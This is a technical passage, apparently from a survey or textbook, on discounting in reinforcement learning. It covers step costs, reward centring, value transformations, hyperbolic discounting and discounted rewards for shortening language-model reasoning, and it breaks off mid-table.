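Step costs and discounting differ most in failed episodes. Discounting reduces the reward for a late success, but a failed episode has no reward to reduce, so failing after 200 steps gives the same return as failing at once. Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps and has a 20% chance of success. With the step cost, its expected return is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so quitting immediately is better. With the discount, its expected return is 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.07, so the agent tries, as it would at any chance of success above zero.

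Which behaviour is right depends on whether wasted time matters. If each step uses electricity or wears out a robot, a failed attempt has a real cost and the reward should include it. If only the result matters, a step cost can make the agent give up on hard problems that it should attempt. The step cost in this example is severe, since even a certain success after 100 steps only breaks even. At 0.001 per step, the attempt would be worth 0.1 and the agent would try. (Discounting does charge for failure when something valuable comes next, because a long failed attempt delays it.)

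Step costs also make any ending attractive, including a bad one. If the goal is worth 1 and lies 100 steps away, a step cost of 0.02 makes the return for reaching it −1. Stepping into adjacent lava gives a return of −0.02, so the agent does that unless the designer adds a penalty for lava large enough that continuing gives the higher return. Discounting instead encourages the agent to delay penalties. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 for failure counts for only 0.37 after 100 steps, so an agent that is bound to fail will put off failing.

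Many designers use a step cost c and a discount together. The total cost of an episode of N steps is then

−c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) = −c/(1 − γ) + γᴺ · c/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a bonus of c/(1−γ) for ending the episode, discounted by how long that takes. A step cost under discounting therefore gives the same optimal behaviour as a reward for stopping, whatever the reason for stopping. At γ = 0.95, a cost of 1 per step acts like a bonus of 20, which explains the twentyfold action gap in the 60-state chain. The total discounted cost can never exceed c/(1−γ), so steps beyond the horizon add almost nothing to it.

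### Gambles on time

Discounting also changes how an agent treats uncertain delays. Suppose one route to a reward of 1 takes exactly 10 steps, while another takes 1 or 21 steps with equal probability. The second takes 11 steps on average, so an undiscounted step cost favours the first. At γ = 0.9, the comparison is

sure route: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

gamble: ½(0.9 + 0.9²¹) = 0.50

and the agent gambles. The chance of arriving very early is worth a lot, while the difference between 10 and 21 steps matters little because the reward has already lost most of its value by then. The agent rates the gamble as highly as a sure route of 6.5 steps.

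Adding a step cost to a discounted task does not remove this preference, since it only adds a discounted bonus for ending. At γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 per step without a goal reward, the gamble is worth −4.95 and the sure route −6.51. Raising γ above about 0.98 makes the sure route better. A designer who cares about the average time to finish needs a discount close to 1 or an undiscounted step cost, and should measure the spread of finishing times as well as the average.

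The same impatience can make an agent accept a lower chance of success. Suppose a quick route reaches the goal in one step 90% of the time and otherwise fails for good. A slow route has only a 1% chance of reaching the goal at each step, but always gets there eventually. At γ = 0.99, the quick route is worth 0.89 and the slow one 0.50. At γ = 0.9999, the slow route is worth 0.99 and becomes the better choice. But if its chance per step were 0.01%, it would be worth only 0.50 even at γ = 0.9999.

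Alur and colleagues prove that discounting cannot solve this problem in general. For any discounted reward function chosen in advance, even one that depends on the whole history, some transition probabilities make the agent prefer a policy that is less likely to reach the goal. Giving a reward of 1 at every step after the goal is reached and maximising the long-run average reward avoids the problem, because delays then don't matter.

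Average rewards, however, can be sensitive to small modelling errors. Alur and colleagues give an example where a policy is optimal in a model with arbitrarily small errors in its transition probabilities, yet certain to fail in the real environment. With discounted rewards, a sufficiently accurate model always leads to a nearly optimal policy, but discounting sometimes favours a faster policy over one that is more likely to succeed.

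### Reward centring

A constant shift does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends, but it can make the policy much harder to learn. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use this fact to make high discounts practical. For a given policy with average reward r̄ per step, they split the value of a state into two parts:

V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + centred value of s

The first part is the same in every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose actions, but the agent still has to learn it. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to this part.

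For example, suppose the agent moves around a loop of three states, A, B and C, and gets a reward of 3 for leaving A and nothing otherwise. The average reward is 1 per step.

| Discount | Values of A, B, C | Centred values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, a 2% error in the value of A is as large as the difference between A and B. Reward centring subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, so the agent learns the smaller, centred values directly. These values hardly change with the discount. Centring does not change the action gaps or the discount itself.

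### Estimating the average reward

The simplest method keeps a running average R̄ and moves it a little towards each new reward:

R̄ ← R̄ + β(r − R̄)

This works when the agent learns about the policy it is following. Q-learning learns about the best policy while the agent also tries other actions, so a running average of the rewards may be wrong. An error of k in the average leaves an offset of k/(1−γ) in every value. In one of the paper's tests, the policy being evaluated earned 0.25 per step, but the policy that collected the data earned about 0.5. Using the second figure as the average at γ = 0.99 creates an offset of −25, the same size as the offset of 25 without centring. A wrong average does not change which action is best, but it can remove the gain in learning speed.

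Naik and colleagues therefore also adjust the average with the temporal-difference error:

δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

If rewards are better than the current estimates imply, the estimates of the value and the average reward both rise. In Q-learning, the largest action value in s′ replaces V(s′), and the value of the action chosen in s replaces V(s). The paper proves that Q-learning with a table of values still converges, though the final R̄ need not equal the true average reward.

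In a special case where the agent visits all state–action pairs equally often, the remaining offset is r̄/(1 − γ + ηn), where n is the number of pairs. With 20 pairs, η = 1/16 and γ = 0.99, the offset is about 0.8r̄ instead of 100r̄. It also stays bounded as γ approaches 1, the property that matters most for long horizons.

### How well centring works

The clearest results come from a never-ending task in which an agent decides which incoming jobs to accept on a limited number of servers. Each accepted job gives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Naik and colleagues ran Q-learning 50 times at each setting, with 80,000 steps per run. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse at high discount factors, while the version with centred rewards matched or beat it at every discount factor and kept improving as γ rose to 1.

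The agents' learned values help explain the difference. At γ = 0.99, the typical value was 268 without centring and 0.4 with it. An offset of 268 implies an average reward of about 2.7, so at γ = 0.999 the uncentred values should have been near 2,700. They had reached only 1,434 when training ended, so the agent was probably still learning the offset.

The researchers also added constants from −8 to 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently depending on the constant, while centred Q-learning was almost unaffected. Part of this difference may come from exploration, which negative rewards encourage as step penalties do. The experiment does not separate the effect of exploration from the difficulty of learning a large offset.

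Results on three other tasks were similar, including two with neural networks. On a game of catching falling fruit, however, the ordinary method already did well at high discounts when it used a linear approximation. Centring became important there only after the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward. The benefit therefore depends on how far the average reward is from zero. (In OpenAI Five, each team's rewards had the other team's average subtracted, so in games against itself the average was zero anyway.)

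In preliminary tests, centring slightly improved PPO on all six simulated robots, with the largest improvement on Humanoid. But there were only ten runs per robot, and the researchers had not tuned the many settings carefully, so the evidence for centring is much stronger for Q-learning than for PPO.

Centring might also help methods that raise the discount during training. In the three-state loop, raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the value of state A from 11 to 101, but its centred value only from 1.07 to 1.01. A centred agent would therefore have little to relearn. Naik and colleagues suggested this use but did not test it.

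Other changes to the reward may help more than centring when actions are hard to tell apart by their rewards. Han, Zhang and Meng (2025), in *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms*, studied simulated traffic, where a vehicle's situation changes slowly and most actions earn similar rewards. They rewarded vehicles for changes in position relative to their target lane. Their agents learned faster than agents with centred rewards and drove more safely and efficiently.

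This comparison changes more than a constant, so it provides little evidence about centring itself. The change also affects the look-ahead. If f(s) is a reward for being in a good position, using f(s′) − f(s) instead of f(s′) multiplies that part of the return by 1 − γ, apart from a constant. At γ = 0.99, position then counts for 1% as much relative to the other rewards, unless the designer raises its weight.

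### Why centring suits only tasks that never end

Naik and colleagues warn against centring rewards in episodic tasks. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, the average reward is −1. Subtracting it makes every reward zero, so all policies become equally good, including those that never reach the goal. Naik and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which subtracting a well-chosen constant helped in some episodic tasks, but they don't expect this to work in general.

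Restarting the task automatically after each episode makes it a continuing task, but also changes the objective from reward per episode to reward per step. For example, earning 12 points in 20 steps is better per episode than earning 10 points in 10 steps, but worse per step. In the grid world, every policy would still earn −1 per step after this change, so the designer would also have to add a reward for reaching the goal.

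In their robot tests, Naik and colleagues restarted a robot whenever it fell and gave it a large penalty. The size of the penalty determines how much risk the agent will take to move faster, so a designer who converts a task this way has to choose the penalty as carefully as any other reward.

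## Transforming values instead of rewards

Reward centring makes values easier to learn by removing a constant they all share. A value transformation instead changes the scale on which the learner stores the values, while the rewards and the discount stay the same. Researchers have used one scale to train at discounts close to 1 and another to train at low discounts. Changing the scale preserves the optimal policies in deterministic tasks, but it can change how the agent treats risk in stochastic ones.

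### The transformed update

Let h be an increasing function that compresses large numbers, such as a square root. For each state and action, the learner stores h(value) instead of the value itself. Each update has four steps:

1. Find the largest stored number in the next state and undo h, which gives an ordinary value.
2. Multiply that value by γ and add the reward.
3. Apply h to the sum.
4. Move the stored number for the current state and action a little towards the result.

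If Q̃ is the stored number, the target of the update is

h(r + γh⁻¹(max Q̃(s′, ·)))

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, used the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

where sign(z) is 1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones. The last term keeps the inverse of h from becoming too steep.

| Value | Stored number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
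| 100 | 10.05 |
| 1,000 | 40.6 |
| 10,000 | 199 |

Suppose the best action in the next state has a stored number of 10.05, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. Undoing h gives 100, discounting gives 99, adding the reward gives 100, and applying h gives 10.05 again. The update adds the reward on the ordinary scale, so rewards add up correctly.

Reward clipping, by contrast, compresses each reward before the rewards are added up. In a bowling game with a single throw, an example from Pohlen and colleagues, clipping gives one pin the same reward as ten. Squashed values are stored as 0.42 for one pin and 2.4 for ten, so ten pins are still better.

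### Training at discounts near 1

An agent that earns a reward of 1 per step has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, but the transformed value only rises from 10 to 41. The transformation also shrinks noise in the targets, so an error of 10 near a value of 1,000 becomes about 0.26. Very large targets therefore disturb the network less, and the same settings can work for games with very different scores.

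Squashing shrinks the gaps between action values by the same factor as the noise, so it doesn't make the actions in a given state easier to tell apart. A difference of 1 between two action values becomes 0.36 when the values are near 1, but only 0.026 when they are near 1,000. A large constant offset in the values therefore makes the stored gaps smaller, and reward centring could prevent this in tasks that never end.

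Pohlen and colleagues trained agents on 42 Atari games with unclipped rewards and a discount of 0.999. The best version outperformed an average human player on 40 of them. Squashing was only one of three main changes; the agents also learned from an expert's demonstrations, and an extra penalty discouraged updates that changed the value of the next state. At high discounts, neighbouring states have very similar values, so a network that raises one value tends to raise the next one too, and the error can compound.

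The researchers removed each change in turn on six games. Agents trained without the extra penalty learned faster at first, but then their performance collapsed. Training stayed stable without squashing, but scores were much lower. The penalty was therefore the main reason training was stable at a discount of 0.999, while squashing helped the agents learn better policies at that discount. An alternative that continually rescales the targets to zero mean and unit variance also did worse than squashing, although that comparison used shorter runs.

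Several later agents adopted the transformation. *Lucid Dreaming for Experience Replay* (2020) reports that the transformation improved A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues introduced R2D2, an agent with a memory, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. R2D2 also used the transformation and quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games.

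Training can still become unstable at high discounts when values are squashed. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) ran R2D2 with a discount of 0.9999. It beat the human score on Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, but training became very unstable across the full set of games. Their own agent also squashes values, but learns 32 policies with different discounts, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and different amounts of exploration.

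Before each episode, an algorithm picks one of these policies, favouring those with high recent scores. The agent quickly settled on a high discount for Skiing and generally used a low one for Hero. It was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, though Skiing took 78 billion frames. Adding only the choice of discounts to a version of R2D2 raised the number of games above the human benchmark from 52 to 54. Unlike the meta-gradient method of Xu and colleagues, the selection algorithm chooses discounts based on the undiscounted score.

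### Why random outcomes cause trouble

In a deterministic task, the optimal action values satisfy Q*(s, a) = r + γ max Q*(s′, ·). Applying h to both sides gives

h(Q*(s, a)) = h(r + γ max h⁻¹(h(Q*(s′, ·))))

so the numbers h(Q*) solve the transformed equation. Because h is increasing, the action with the largest stored number is also the one with the largest value. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the updates converge to these numbers.

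In a random task, the learner averages the squashed outcomes, which can make the worse action look better, as square roots of rewards did in the earlier coin-flip example:

| Choice | Mean reward | Average stored number |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 3 | 3 | 1.03 |
| 40% chance of 10 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Sure −3 | −3 | −1.03 |
| 40% chance of −10 | −4 | −0.97 |

The agent takes the sure reward of 3 over a gamble with a higher mean. When the outcomes are losses, it takes the gamble even though the gamble loses more on average than the sure option. Both choices are wrong, and more training won't correct them.

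With squashed values, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can also change the optimal policy. If the designer divides all rewards by 10, the stored number is 0.143 for the sure reward and 0.170 for the gamble, so the agent takes the gamble.

Squashing can also shorten the look-ahead. Suppose an undiscounted episode (γ = 1) has a 1% chance of ending at each step, which ordinarily acts like a discount of 0.99. With squashed values, a state worth 100 loses about 1.7% per step instead of 1%, as if the discount were 0.983. The horizon at that value falls from 100 steps to about 60 without any change to γ.

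There is also no proof that the updates converge in stochastic tasks at useful discounts. The guarantee from Pohlen and colleagues covers only discounts below about 0.02 for their choice of h. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still converge at 0.999. Success on Atari is weak evidence about stochastic tasks, because the games are deterministic unless researchers add noise.

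### Logarithms for low discounts

Van Seijen and colleagues use the same kind of update for the opposite purpose, to make low discounts work. Their experiments on the 50-state chain suggested that low discounts fail with shared parameters because action gaps differ too much between states. To measure the differences, they take the base-10 logarithm of each gap and compute the standard deviation across states.

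The square-root function doesn't fix this problem. It roughly halves all values well below 1, so their gaps stay as uneven as before. Van Seijen and colleagues use a logarithm instead:

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d

Suppose the right action leads to a reward of 1 after n steps, while the wrong action wastes two steps. The actions are worth γⁿ and γⁿ⁺². Without the added γᵏ, their logarithms would differ by 2 ln(1/γ) at any distance from the goal. With γ = 0.5, k = 20 and c = 1, the gaps are as follows:

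| Steps to the reward (n) | Ordinary gap | Gap after the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.0000007 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0007 |

The term γᵏ is necessary because an action worth zero would otherwise have a logarithm of minus infinity. Values well below γᵏ become nearly equal after the transformation, so the gap vanishes once the reward is much more than k steps away. But if k is too high, actions worth zero get very large negative stored numbers, which makes the gaps uneven again. The constants c and d only scale and shift the stored numbers, though the scale can matter when training neural networks.

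Negative values have no real logarithm. Adding a constant to make them positive doesn't help, because it leaves the gaps at low discounts as uneven as before. The method therefore learns two value functions, one for positive rewards and one for the size of negative rewards. It converts both back to the ordinary scale and subtracts the second from the first before choosing an action.

### Two step sizes to remove the bias

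Averaging logarithms makes random outcomes look worse than they are. A coin flip between 1 and 0.01 has a mean of 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 0.1. Van Seijen and colleagues reduce this bias by splitting each update in two. Let V be the current value on the ordinary scale and U the new target, r plus the discounted value of the next state. The first part moves a fraction of the way from V to U on the ordinary scale:

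Û = V + β_reg(U − V)

The second part moves the stored number towards the logarithm of this intermediate target:

Q̃ ← Q̃ + β_log(f(Û) − Q̃)

If β_reg is small, Û is always close to V. Over such a short distance the logarithm is almost a straight line, and averaging along a straight line causes no error. For the coin flip, ignoring the small term γᵏ, the average update is zero at these values:

| β_reg | Learned value |
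|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 |
| True mean | 0.505 |

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, the method converges to the ordinary optimal action values even in stochastic tasks. The proof requires the product of the two step sizes to meet the usual conditions for Q-learning and β_reg to shrink to zero. Under these conditions, the method keeps the optimal policies for the chosen discount, which squashing in a single step does not guarantee. Based on the straight-line argument, two step sizes may also reduce the bias of the square-root function, but the proof covers only the logarithm.

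### Results on the chain and on Atari

On the 50-state chain, the agent has to go left to reach a reward and avoid a penalty at the right end. The learner updated every state and action in turn, so exploration did not affect the results. Ordinary Q-learning failed when the discount factor was below a threshold, which was higher when more neighbouring states shared parameters. Logarithmic Q-learning did well at all the discount factors tested.

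This supports the idea that uneven gaps caused the failures. However, the agent did well even though the gaps in the value function for penalties were still uneven. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that avoiding penalties usually takes little look-ahead, so tiny gaps far from a penalty may not matter.

LogDQN adds this method to DQN. It was tested on 55 Atari games, with the previous action repeated 25% of the time, which added randomness. In a search on six games, the best discount was 0.96 for LogDQN and 0.99 for DQN, which correspond to horizons of 25 and 100 steps. LogDQN performed well at 0.96, but much lower discounts, such as 0.1 and 0.5, did not improve the results.

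Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that a better match between the training objective and the score only partly explains the performance at a discount of 0.96, and that DQN's other settings may not suit very low discounts. They also chose LogDQN's settings using an older version that lacked the two step sizes. The Atari results therefore show that a moderately shorter horizon can work well, but not that very low discounts can work in complex games.

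Logarithmic Q-learning is most useful when a low discount suits the task but the network can't learn at that discount. In the earlier 12-step task with a deadline, for example, low discounts give the better optimal policy. If the discount is too low for the task, the method only makes the agent more likely to learn the wrong policy.

### Updates that define new preferences

Squashing and logarithmic Q-learning are meant to solve the ordinary task. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, also consider updates that deliberately change what the agent values. They replace the sum r + γV(s′) in the Bellman equation with a general function:

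V(s) = E[f(r, V(s′))]

One example is power discounting, which replaces γV(s′) with

g(V) = (V + 1)^γ − 1

for positive values and mirrors this function for negative ones. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The slope of g is never above γ, so errors shrink in each update at least as fast as with ordinary discounting. (The paper gives the maximum slope as 1, which is too high.)

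After n steps of waiting, a reward R has a value of (R + 1)^(γⁿ) − 1. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of ten steps, the exponent is 0.349:

| Reward | Value under ordinary discounting | Value under power discounting | Share kept under power discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 27% |
| 99 | 34.5 | 3.98 | 4% |

An agent with power discounting would rather have a reward of 4 now than 99 in ten steps. No single horizon describes it, because it is more short-sighted about large rewards than small ones. People, by contrast, tend to discount larger rewards less steeply, according to a 1997 study by Green, Myerson and McFadden cited in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019).

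Power discounting also makes the agent risk-averse. In an example from van Hasselt and colleagues, one action leads to a state worth 1. The other is a gamble that leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p and otherwise ends the episode, so its mean value is 2. Ordinary discounting always favours the gamble. Under power discounting with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the sure option is worth 0.41 and the gamble 0.36, so the agent takes the sure option. At p = 0.5 the gamble is worth 0.62, so the agent takes it.

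The agent's choice also depends on when it learns the outcome. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can choose between a sure reward of 5 in ten steps and a 10% chance of 99 in ten steps. The sure reward is worth 0.87. If the first step determines whether the gamble succeeds, the gamble is worth 0.40, so the agent rejects it. If the outcome stays open until the reward arrives, the gamble is worth 9.9 at that point and 1.30 after ten steps of discounting, so the agent accepts it.

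A designer could avoid this by discounting each complete run and then averaging over runs. The gamble would then be worth 0.40 in both cases. But the optimal policies known for this approach depend on the history of the run, as Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2020) explain in *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*. They prove that when averaging and discounting alternate at every step, as in power discounting, some optimal policy depends only on the current state under fairly general conditions. Such a policy is much easier to learn.

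*Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space* (Stachurski and Peng, 2025) extends the theory to discounts that also vary with the state and may occasionally exceed 1. It proves that optimal policies exist and that the main exact algorithms converge. These theorems concern the new objective, so they don't guarantee that its optimal policies are optimal for the original task.

### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

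One reason to study such objectives is to model hyperbolic discounting, which often fits the behaviour of animals as well as people. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of

1/(1 + kt)

where k sets how steeply the weight falls. It predicts preference reversals. A person may prefer $1 now to $2 in a week, but also prefer $2 in 20 weeks to $1 in 19 weeks. With k = 2 per week, the values are 1 and 0.67 in the first case, and 0.026 and 0.049 in the second. Ordinary discounting can't produce this pattern, because a week's wait always multiplies the value by the same factor.

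Van Hasselt and colleagues propose a change of rewards that is meant to reproduce hyperbolic choices with an ordinary discount. It applies to episodes where the only reward comes at the end. With a reference reward r₀, the formula is

g(R) = r₀ exp[η(R/r₀ − 1)], where η = −ln(γ)/k

An agent that maximises γᵗg(R) prefers a reward R after t steps to an immediate r₀ exactly when R/r₀ > 1 + kt, as under hyperbolic discounting. With γ = 0.9, k = 1 and r₀ = 1, g transforms a reward of 3 into 1.235, and discounting over two steps reduces this to 1.235 × 0.81 ≈ 1, so the agent is indifferent between a reward of 3 in two steps and an immediate reward of 1.

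The proof relies on g(0) = 0, because steps without a reward must add nothing. Van Hasselt and colleagues state that their formula has this property, but it gives

g(0) = r₀γ^(1/k)

which is 0.9 in the example. An agent trained on these rewards would collect 0.9 for every step of waiting. Ten such steps have a discounted value of 5.9, so the agent would prefer waiting for nothing to an immediate reward of 1.

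Setting g(0) to zero by hand repairs the proof but makes g jump at zero, so a reward of 0.001 counts as about 0.9 while no reward counts as 0. Even then, the transform matches hyperbolic discounting only when one option is the immediate reference reward. Between two delayed rewards, the agent chooses the one with the larger R/r₀ − kt. Delaying both by 19 weeks subtracts 19k from each, so its choice never reverses.

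### Why a single recursion cannot reverse a preference

This limitation applies to any fixed recursion in which a higher next value always gives a higher current value. Let F(x) = f(0, x) be the value of waiting one step without a reward for something worth x. Suppose the agent values a small early reward at a and a larger later one at b, with a > b. The proof takes two steps:

1. If both options move one step into the future, their values become F(a) and F(b). Since F is increasing, F(a) > F(b).
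2. The same argument applies to each further step, so the small early reward is still worth more after any number of them.

The preference can weaken but not reverse. This holds for ordinary discounting, power discounting and the reward transform, whatever the function f does to rewards.

It also covers a recursion called HDTD, which Alexander and Brown proposed in 2010 as a model of hyperbolic discounting:

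V(s) = E[(r + V(s′))/(1 + kV(s′))]

A reward R that is t steps away then has a value of R/(1 + kRt). With k = 1, a reward of 1 now is worth 1, while a reward of 2 one step later is worth 0.67. If both are delayed by another 19 steps, the smaller reward is still worth more, at 0.050 compared with 0.049. According to Fedus and colleagues, HDTD adds two parameters to adjust for the size of the reward. If these parameters differ between the two options, the agent no longer uses one fixed recursion and the proof doesn't apply.

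### Mixing many discounts

An agent can reproduce preference reversals if it stores several values for each state. Suppose it learns one value with a discount of 0.1 and another with 0.8, then acts on their average. It compares a reward of 1 with a reward of 2 that comes one step later:

| Delay before the earlier reward | Value of 1 | Value of 2, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1.00 | 0.90 |
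| 1 step | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 5 steps | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The short-sighted value favours the early reward, but this value shrinks quickly as the delay grows, and the far-sighted value then determines the choice. The proof above doesn't apply, because the current average can't be calculated from the next state's average alone.

Fedus and colleagues use many discounts to approximate the hyperbolic curve. For k = 1, the exact relation is

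1/(1 + t) = ∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ

so hyperbolic discounting is an equal mixture of all discounts between 0 and 1. Other values of k need unequal weights. In practice the agent learns a limited number of action values, each with its own discount, and acts on their weighted sum. The highest discount has to stay below 1 to keep learning stable, which makes the approximation less accurate.

The relation holds when all the action values are for the same policy. Running Q-learning separately for each discount estimates the values of different policies, so in a task with several decisions, the sum may describe a mixture of plans that no single agent could carry out.

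### Discounting for an unknown risk

There is also a practical argument for the hyperbolic curve. A known chance of ending at each step acts like an ordinary discount, as the previous section showed. If the agent doesn't know this chance, it should average over its possible values. Sozou showed in 1998 that if the risk is constant within an episode but varies between episodes with an exponential distribution of mean k, the probability of surviving t steps is the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt).

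The argument justifies the curve at the start of an episode, but not restarting it at every later decision. An agent that has survived for a long time has evidence that its risk is low. With k = 2 per week, an agent that has survived 19 weeks should value a reward of 2 in one more week at

2 × (1 + 38)/(1 + 40) = 1.90

and wait for it instead of taking 1 now. A hyperbolic agent that starts the curve again would value it at 0.67 and take the 1. To act correctly, the agent needs to know how much time has passed.

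Fedus and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a task with a single decision. The agent chooses between paths, where path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. They trained the agent without any risk, then tested it with a different unknown risk in every episode. With the correct k of 0.05, the mixture's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount.

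Much of this advantage disappeared when the agent misjudged the risk. When it assumed a k of 0.1, twice the true value, the error rose to 0.493. When the true risk followed a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for a single discount of 0.975. An agent using that single discount also chose the right path in the original test, so the experiment shows better value estimates but not necessarily better choices.

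On Atari, the researchers added the mixture to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The combined agent scored higher than plain Rainbow on 14 of 19 games, with three seeds per game. Another agent, which learned values for all the discounts but acted on only one of them, did nearly as well. The improvement therefore probably came from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, not from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting. Learning these predictions may help the network represent the game.

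## Shortening a language model's reasoning

Language-model training usually has no discount, but some developers add one because it makes the model write shorter answers.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 200, although the longer answer takes more computation and makes the user wait. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that some models write long answers even to "What is 2+3?". Accuracy tends to keep rising as a model uses more tokens, but discounted accuracy rises and then falls, so a discount rewards stopping.

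Researchers disagree about whether shorter reasoning reduces accuracy. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found that correct answers are usually much shorter than wrong ones. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, one small model used an average of 3,518 tokens for correct answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. Hard questions lead to both long answers and wrong ones, so this doesn't show that length causes mistakes. A better test is to train a model to write less and measure how its accuracy changes.

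### Discounting the reward for a correct answer

Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning:

R = γᴷ · r_correct + r_format

Here K is the number of reasoning tokens, and r_format is a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer is worth 0.98 after 200 reasoning tokens and 0.82 after 2,000, while a wrong answer is worth 0 at any length.

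The formatting reward keeps its full size, and K leaves out the tokens of the tags and the final answer. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers. (The training library VERL discounts both kinds of reward, so changing its γ setting gives a different objective from this one.)

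A model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. Ayoub and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model and regularly replace the reference with the current model. The model can then change only a little at a time, but the changes can add up. A fixed reference would keep pulling it back towards its original, longer answers.

### Why accuracy comes first

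Let p be the chance of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct answers. If every token counts, the expected reward is

J = p × (average of γ^(length − 1) over correct answers)

Write ε for 1 − γ. When ε is small, (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to 1 − nε, with an error of at most n(n − 1)ε²/2. The expected reward is therefore

J ≈ p[1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks to zero, so the more accurate policy has the higher return. If two policies are equally accurate, the one with shorter correct answers has the higher return. Ayoub and colleagues use this to prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

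Suppose one policy answers correctly 90% of the time using 400 tokens, and another answers correctly 88% of the time using 200. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above 0.99989. At γ = 0.999, the 200-token policy would have the higher discounted reward even if it were correct only 74% of the time.

As a rule of thumb, saving n tokens is worth a relative loss of accuracy of about (1 − γ)n. At γ = 0.9999, saving 100 tokens is worth a loss of about 1%. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and its designer would accept a 1% loss only to save 1,000 of them, γ needs to be about 0.99999.

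The approximation also becomes less reliable as answers get longer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the bound on its error is 0.02 at γ = 0.9999, but about 2 at γ = 0.999, which is too large to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes a finite set of policies, but a model that samples its tokens has infinitely many. Ayoub and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to models that always pick the most likely token, though training still optimises the sampling version. The threshold for γ also depends on the question, so a discount that is harmless for simple arithmetic may be too strong for a long proof.

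### How GRPO changes the strength of a discount

Ayoub and colleagues train with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can cancel much of the designer's choice of γ. Suppose the model answers a question correctly four times, with the same formatting reward each time:

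| | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at γ = 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| Advantage | 1.35 | 0.44 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Reward at γ = 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.741 | 0.670 |
| Advantage | 1.39 | 0.40 | −0.49 | −1.30 |

The push towards short answers is almost the same in both cases, although the second discount is ten times as strong. Without a discount, all four advantages would be zero.

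If the 400-token answer were wrong, its advantage at γ = 0.9999 would be −1.73, and the other three would lie between 0.55 and 0.60. Correctness would then matter far more than length. So even a weak discount creates strong pressure to shorten answers to questions the model always gets right, and the exact value of γ matters mainly for questions it sometimes gets wrong.

### Results with a discounted reward

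The table shows first-attempt accuracy and average response length after training with and without the discount.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
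| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
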